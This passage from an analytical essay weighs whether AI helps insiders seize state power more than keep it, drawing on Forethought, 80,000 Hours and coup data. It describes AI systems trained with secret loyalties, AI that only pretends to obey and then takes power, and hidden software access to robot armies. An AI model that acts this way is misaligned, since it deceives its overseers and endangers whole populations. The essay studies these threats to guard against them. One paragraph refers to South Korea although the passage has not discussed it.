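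Plotters can also trigger a response on purpose. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly carries out a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and uses the crisis to claim emergency powers. If the law let automated forces take over the capital whenever networks and leaders came under attack, he could trigger the takeover by staging such an attack. De Bruin notes that rulers who survive a real coup attempt often use it to justify repression, as Erdoğan did when he purged the military and civil service after the 2016 attempt.

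So it seems best to automate only the responses that do little harm if the alarm is false. A system could open backup channels, move successors to new places, wake every member of parliament and tell them where to meet. It would also need a prepared way to call off the response. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. Officials knew within minutes that it was false, but they had no correction prepared, and one reached people's phones only 38 minutes after the warning.

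Starting low-risk responses like these automatically would cut much of the time spent reaching others, but troop movements are too dangerous to start that way. In the time budget above, moving troops takes 60 of the 90 minutes that remain after advance orders have shortened the response. Governments can safely reduce that time only by stationing loyal forces near the places they would protect, which also puts those forces where coup plotters would need them.

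## Whether AI changes seizing power more than keeping it

If AI helps an insider take over a state, it might help that person even more in the years that follow. The claim that AI matters most during the seizure therefore depends on comparing the two stages.

One rough way to compare the two is to count the years a country spends under rulers who took power illegally. This equals the number of successful seizures multiplied by the average length of rule. A country with five successful coups in a century, whose leaders last eight years each, spends 40 years under them. Doubling either the number of coups or the length of rule would make it 80 years. On this measure, AI changes seizing power more than keeping it if it multiplies the number of successful seizures by more than it multiplies the average length of rule. The measure leaves out how badly the rulers behave and treats consolidation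 and entrenchment as one stage.

### Seizing comes first

The simplest argument for the claim is that nobody can entrench power without first seizing it, so defenders who stop the seizure also prevent entrenchment.

This shows that seizing power is necessary, but not that AI changes it more than keeping power. Keeping power is necessary too, since a junta that falls within a week adds almost nothing to the total. If AI left coups as hard as they are now but let the winners rule for a century, each ruler would still have to seize power first, but AI would have changed only how long they kept it.

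A more practical version of the argument is that defenders should concentrate on preventing seizures, because an entrenched regime may be impossible to remove. This is sensible advice, but the reason for it is that AI may help rulers keep power. If AI didn't help them after a takeover, preventing one would be less urgent, because people could hope to remove them later.

Seizing power doesn't always come before securing it, either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may stop depending on their citizens without anyone deliberately grabbing power. An elected government could then become almost impossible to remove without yet having done anything illegal. 80,000 Hours also notes that a power grab could be the final step if power had already become very concentrated.

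### Why soldiers in stable democracies refuse

A better argument is that AI could make coups feasible in countries where they almost never happen. Forethought thinks mature democracies avoid coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. The stakes could also be higher than in past coups. Forethought warns that whoever took over the country that leads in AI might eventually control the rest of the world.

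But a faster strike would not remove the obstacle. The worked example of an officer's choice can show why. That officer cared only about ending up on the winning side and avoiding punishment. Now suppose he also thinks the coup is wrong, so that joining costs him C whatever the outcome. As before, L is his loss if he joins and the coup fails, M is his loss if he resists and it succeeds, and p is the chance he gives it. He prefers joining to resisting when

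p > (1 + L + C) / (2 + L + M).

If C is at least 1 + M, the right-hand side is at least 1 whatever the value of L, so he never joins. Killing everyone who could punish him lowers L, and a convincing broadcast raises p, but neither can make him join.

A fast strike can still keep him from resisting. With M = 1 and C = 2, he resists while he gives the coup less than a 50 percent chance, and stays in barracks once he thinks it is more likely than not to succeed. Keeping him in barracks would be enough if the plotters already had a few people willing to act. 80,000 Hours repeats two of De Bruin's examples, in which 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

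In a stable democracy, the plotters may not find even those few. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are "very, very opposed to breaking the law", so a president who wanted their help with a coup would probably not get it. Robots that obey one person would solve this problem, because for them C is zero. The coup therefore becomes feasible when robots replace the soldiers who would refuse, which happens long before the strike.

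It could also take place in public. In one Forethought scenario, tensions with a rival power lead an army to buy robots in a hurry. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the makers train them to follow both him and the law without specifying which takes priority. Davidson thinks current American law might permit robots that simply obey the president, although he believes this would violate the Constitution's evident intent. Opponents of such a purchase would have months or years to object.

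### How much room AI has to make a difference

Where plotters already succeed about half the time, AI can at most double their success rate. The scope varies with who the plotters are:

| Plotters | Success rate without AI | Largest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All plotters, 1950–2010 | 49.7% | 2.0 |
| Elite officers | 76.4% | 1.3 |
| Combat officers | 29% | 3.4 |

AI could also lead to more attempts, and that effect has no such ceiling. It would matter most where attempts are now rare. As an invented example, suppose a stable democracy has one coup attempt every 500 years and one attempt in ten succeeds, which gives 0.02 successful coups per century. If AI made every attempt succeed but caused no new ones, the figure would rise to 0.2. If AI led to an attempt every 50 years and half of them succeeded, it would rise to 1, which is 50 times the original.

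The next table adds the length of rule. Autocrats who did not die in office ruled for about seven years on average, and the table is based on the assumption that AI could raise this to 70.

| What AI changes | Successful coups per century | Years each ruler lasts | Years per century under such rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Keeping only | 0.02 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Seizing only | 1 | 7 | 7 |
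| Both | 1 | 70 | 70 |

With these figures, AI changes seizing power by a factor of 50 and keeping it by a factor of 10. In a country that already has frequent coups, though, a tenfold increase in length of rule would easily outweigh a doubled success rate. So the claim is much more plausible for stable democracies, where the gain comes from making attempts possible rather than from winning them faster.

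Even there, the result depends on guesses. Nobody knows how often plotters would succeed in a country that has never had a coup attempt, and a lower guess makes the effect on seizing power look larger. Assuming that AI would keep rulers in power longer makes it look smaller by comparison. If AI let rulers stay for thousands of years, as Forethought's work on lock-in suggests it could, no plausible change in the number of coups would matter as much.

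### Robots in the ministries

The earlier thought experiments removed a country's leaders, once with nobody claiming power and once with the army chief behind the strike. A third can separate speed from obedience. Suppose that, in some future year, robots make up part of a country's army. At four o'clock one morning, a deputy defence minister orders 2,000 of them to occupy the ministries, the parliament, the broadcaster and army headquarters. By five he holds every building, though no soldier or official has joined him.

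Now change how fast the robots are and whom they obey:

| | The robots obey him | The robots refuse unlawful orders |
|---|---|---|
| The occupation takes an hour | He holds the buildings before anyone can organise | Nothing happens, and his orders expose the plot |
| The occupation takes three days | He holds the buildings unless someone gathers enough troops or switches the robots off | Nothing happens, and his orders expose the plot |

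Speed helps someone seizing power only if the robots obey him and somebody else could still stop them. If human troops make up most of the army, taking an hour instead of three days could decide the outcome, but he can take his time if most of the army consists of robots that obey him or stay passive.

A president might choose to seize power more gradually if he could rely on his robot army. Davidson told AXRP that such a president would probably show no more force than necessary, because it would help him if people still saw his rule as legitimate. He would ignore one legal limit after another and use drones to clear protests, probably without shooting everyone. He would dismiss or jail anyone who flatly refused to go along.

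One of Forethought's fictional scenarios does end suddenly. Nathan Reeves, the head of a government AI project, orders combat robots to surround the White House, and military leaders find that they can't countermand him. This last step is quick because Reeves had already spent a long time replacing his researchers with AI systems loyal to him, and those systems had passed the loyalty on to each new generation until it reached the army's drones and tanks.

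### Whether the same robots keep him there

Someone who seizes the ministries doesn't automatically gain the cooperation of the people who work in them. Robots that can guard a door can't necessarily pay pensions or run a power grid. Wolfgang Kapp's troops held Berlin in 1920, but a general strike still defeated him. If AI had replaced only soldiers, a new ruler would have to get officials and workers to cooperate by paying or frightening them, as past dictators did. A strike would do him little harm if AI had replaced officials and workers too.

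There may therefore be a period in which AI helps more with seizing power than with keeping it, because armies have automated and the rest of the economy has not. A defender of the strong claim needs this timing argument. 80,000 Hours cites Metaculus forecasters who gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. It also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but expected every occupation to be automated much later. These forecasts are weak evidence for a long gap, because a few autonomous weapons are far from an automated army.

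A robot army would greatly help a ruler keep power after the takeover, even without an automated economy. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. Robots that wouldn't conspire against the deputy minister and would fire on crowds when ordered would reduce both dangers from his first day in power.

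This changes if someone else can take the robots from him. An engineer with a hidden way into their software, or a rival with better hacking tools, could do to him what he did to the government. The easier AI makes a sudden seizure, the more exposed each new ruler is to the next one. AI would then do more to help people seize power than keep it, leading to frequent coups and short reigns. That could happen if several factions have similar AI, whereas a ruler with a large lead could probably fix the weaknesses in his own forces.

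The robots could also have goals of their own. Forethought notes that someone might stage a coup without realizing that their AI systems are only pretending to obey. The coup might succeed until the AI systems took power themselves. In that case, AI would have helped the plotter seize power but not keep it.

### A lead that may not last

Exclusive access to powerful AI may not last long, which gives whoever has it a reason to act at once. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its rivals do the same within months. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that a leading developer's rapid progress might fizzle out and let others catch up. If a plotter waits, the government's AI could repair the flaws the plot relies on.

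Waiting also gives people more chances to discover a plot. Davidson told AXRP that a company could train a secret loyalty into a model and be found out five years later, if someone invented a new test and a copy of the model still existed. As an invented example, suppose secretly loyal systems spread through an army at one percentage point a month, and each month brings a 3 percent chance of discovery. A plotter who needs 10 percent of the army would have a 74 percent chance of getting there undetected, compared with 30 percent for one who waits for 40 percent of the army.

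The trouble with this argument is that rivals may catch up before the new ruler's control is secure. He would then hold the capital against opponents with AI as good as his own, while much of the army and the economy still depended on people he hadn't replaced. A defender of the argument can accept this, since it would mean that AI had helped the ruler take power and then stopped helping. But the argument then works only for leads of intermediate length. A week would be too short to prepare much, and ten years could be long enough to build a loyal army and an automated administration.

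A successful seizure could also lengthen the lead. Forethought lists ways in which a leading project could stay ahead:

- It could buy more computer chips than its rivals.
- It could lobby for restrictions on them.
- It could sabotage their work.

A person who controlled the state could do all of this more easily and could also close rival companies at home, though not abroad. Equally good AI abroad might still not threaten his rule much, because foreign governments have found it easier to remove a leader than to change who runs a country, as in Iran and Venezuela in 2026.

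Forethought adds two reasons why a lead might not be brief. If a government merged its country's AI projects into one, that project could stay ahead for many years. And once AI does the research, getting the newest model a few months before others could mean an enormous difference in ability. In either case, whoever holds the lead has less reason to hurry and more time to use AI to keep power as well as seize it.

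A quick strike also fits poorly with Davidson's view that the obvious use of exclusive access is to get loyal systems into the army. Doing that requires contracts, factories and political support, so a short lead might run out before the robots arrived.

### Sudden strikes and slow self-coups

Opponents have years to organise, sue and vote when someone dismantles a democracy step by step, but only hours to respond to a sudden strike. AI's contribution might therefore seem to be speed, which removes the resistance that slower power grabs meet.

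In Venezuela, two sudden attempts to seize power failed, while Hugo Chávez's gradual one succeeded. In February 1992, as a lieutenant colonel, Chávez led a military coup against the elected government. His forces failed to capture the president, and he surrendered the same day and spent two years in prison. After winning the 1998 election, he gradually dismantled the limits on his power. In April 2002, officers detained him and installed Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business association, who immediately dissolved the legislature and the supreme court. Crowds and loyal soldiers brought Chávez back within two days, and he stayed in office until his death in 2013.

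South Korea is only one country, and sudden self-coups have succeeded elsewhere. In April 1992, Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress overnight with the army's support, and he remained president until 2000. But the comparison suggests why having more time to respond isn't enough to save a democracy. Opponents of a gradual self-coup often lack a moment when everyone agrees that something illegal has happened. A sudden attempt provides one, as the declaration of martial law did in South Korea.

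Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have held up well against military coups but don't look nearly as robust to executive coups, a term that covers gradual self-coups. He gave Venezuela and, speaking in 2025, Hungary as examples. Two examples don't establish a success rate, and 80,000 Hours notes that democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship. The main coup datasets leave out self-coups, so it's hard to tell whether military or executive coups succeed more often. But gradual self-coups do happen, and they need neither a cyberattack nor a strike on leaders.

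AI could also help with the slow route. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, and Forethought expects cheap AI labour to let leaders enforce laws selectively against their opponents. A leader could use AI to replace officials who might refuse orders or leak, including those in electoral commissions. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, the government would have less reason to keep citizens prosperous. None of this needs AI with exceptional political skill. Davidson thinks AI may become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, because it's hard to tell automatically whether a political plan was good.

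A president also has less reason than a company head to strike suddenly. Davidson points out that a president can argue openly that government AI should obey him, while a company head would have to hide the AI's loyalty from testers, employees and the army. The company head therefore needs surprise more but has less legal authority, so soldiers and officials have less reason to obey him afterwards.

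### Power that nobody has to seize

Kulveit and colleagues contrast their argument with accounts of abrupt takeover. They think a state serves its citizens partly because it needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Security forces provide two checks on a government. They can refuse its orders, and they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. AI that replaced police officers and soldiers would weaken both checks, and AI surveillance might let a state stop a protest before the protest put any pressure on the government.

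No one has to intend this result. Armies would automate to keep up with rivals, and ministries to save money. Elections might continue while important decisions were made elsewhere. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live well but have less and less influence. In the extreme one, which they call absolute disempowerment, people might struggle to meet basic needs.

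If they are right, AI could create most of the obstacles to removing a leader before anyone seizes power. Whoever held office then would inherit an advantage that a plotter would otherwise have to win. 80,000 Hours describes something similar in a fictional scenario where two AI companies come to shape nearly every decision of the council that directs American AI development. By 2035 their executives could take over the council by force, but they don't need to.

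80,000 Hours thinks power grabs still matter even if power also concentrates gradually. It names three processes that could concentrate power: AI-enabled power grabs, economic forces that make a few actors extremely rich, and interference with people's ability to understand events and organise. Each could strengthen the others, since wealth makes a power grab easier, and a power grab brings more wealth and more control over information. The experts it consulted disagree about which matters most. Forethought also connects gradual and sudden routes, because a head of state who has already weakened the courts and the legislature would find it easier to push through the use of robots that obey him.

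*Gradual Disempowerment* only partly supports the common view about keeping power. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure how much influence people are losing but report no measurements, so their case rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. They also don't assume that a human ruler ends up in control. In some of their outcomes, politicians and citizens both lose control of decisions, and nobody has seized power or kept it.
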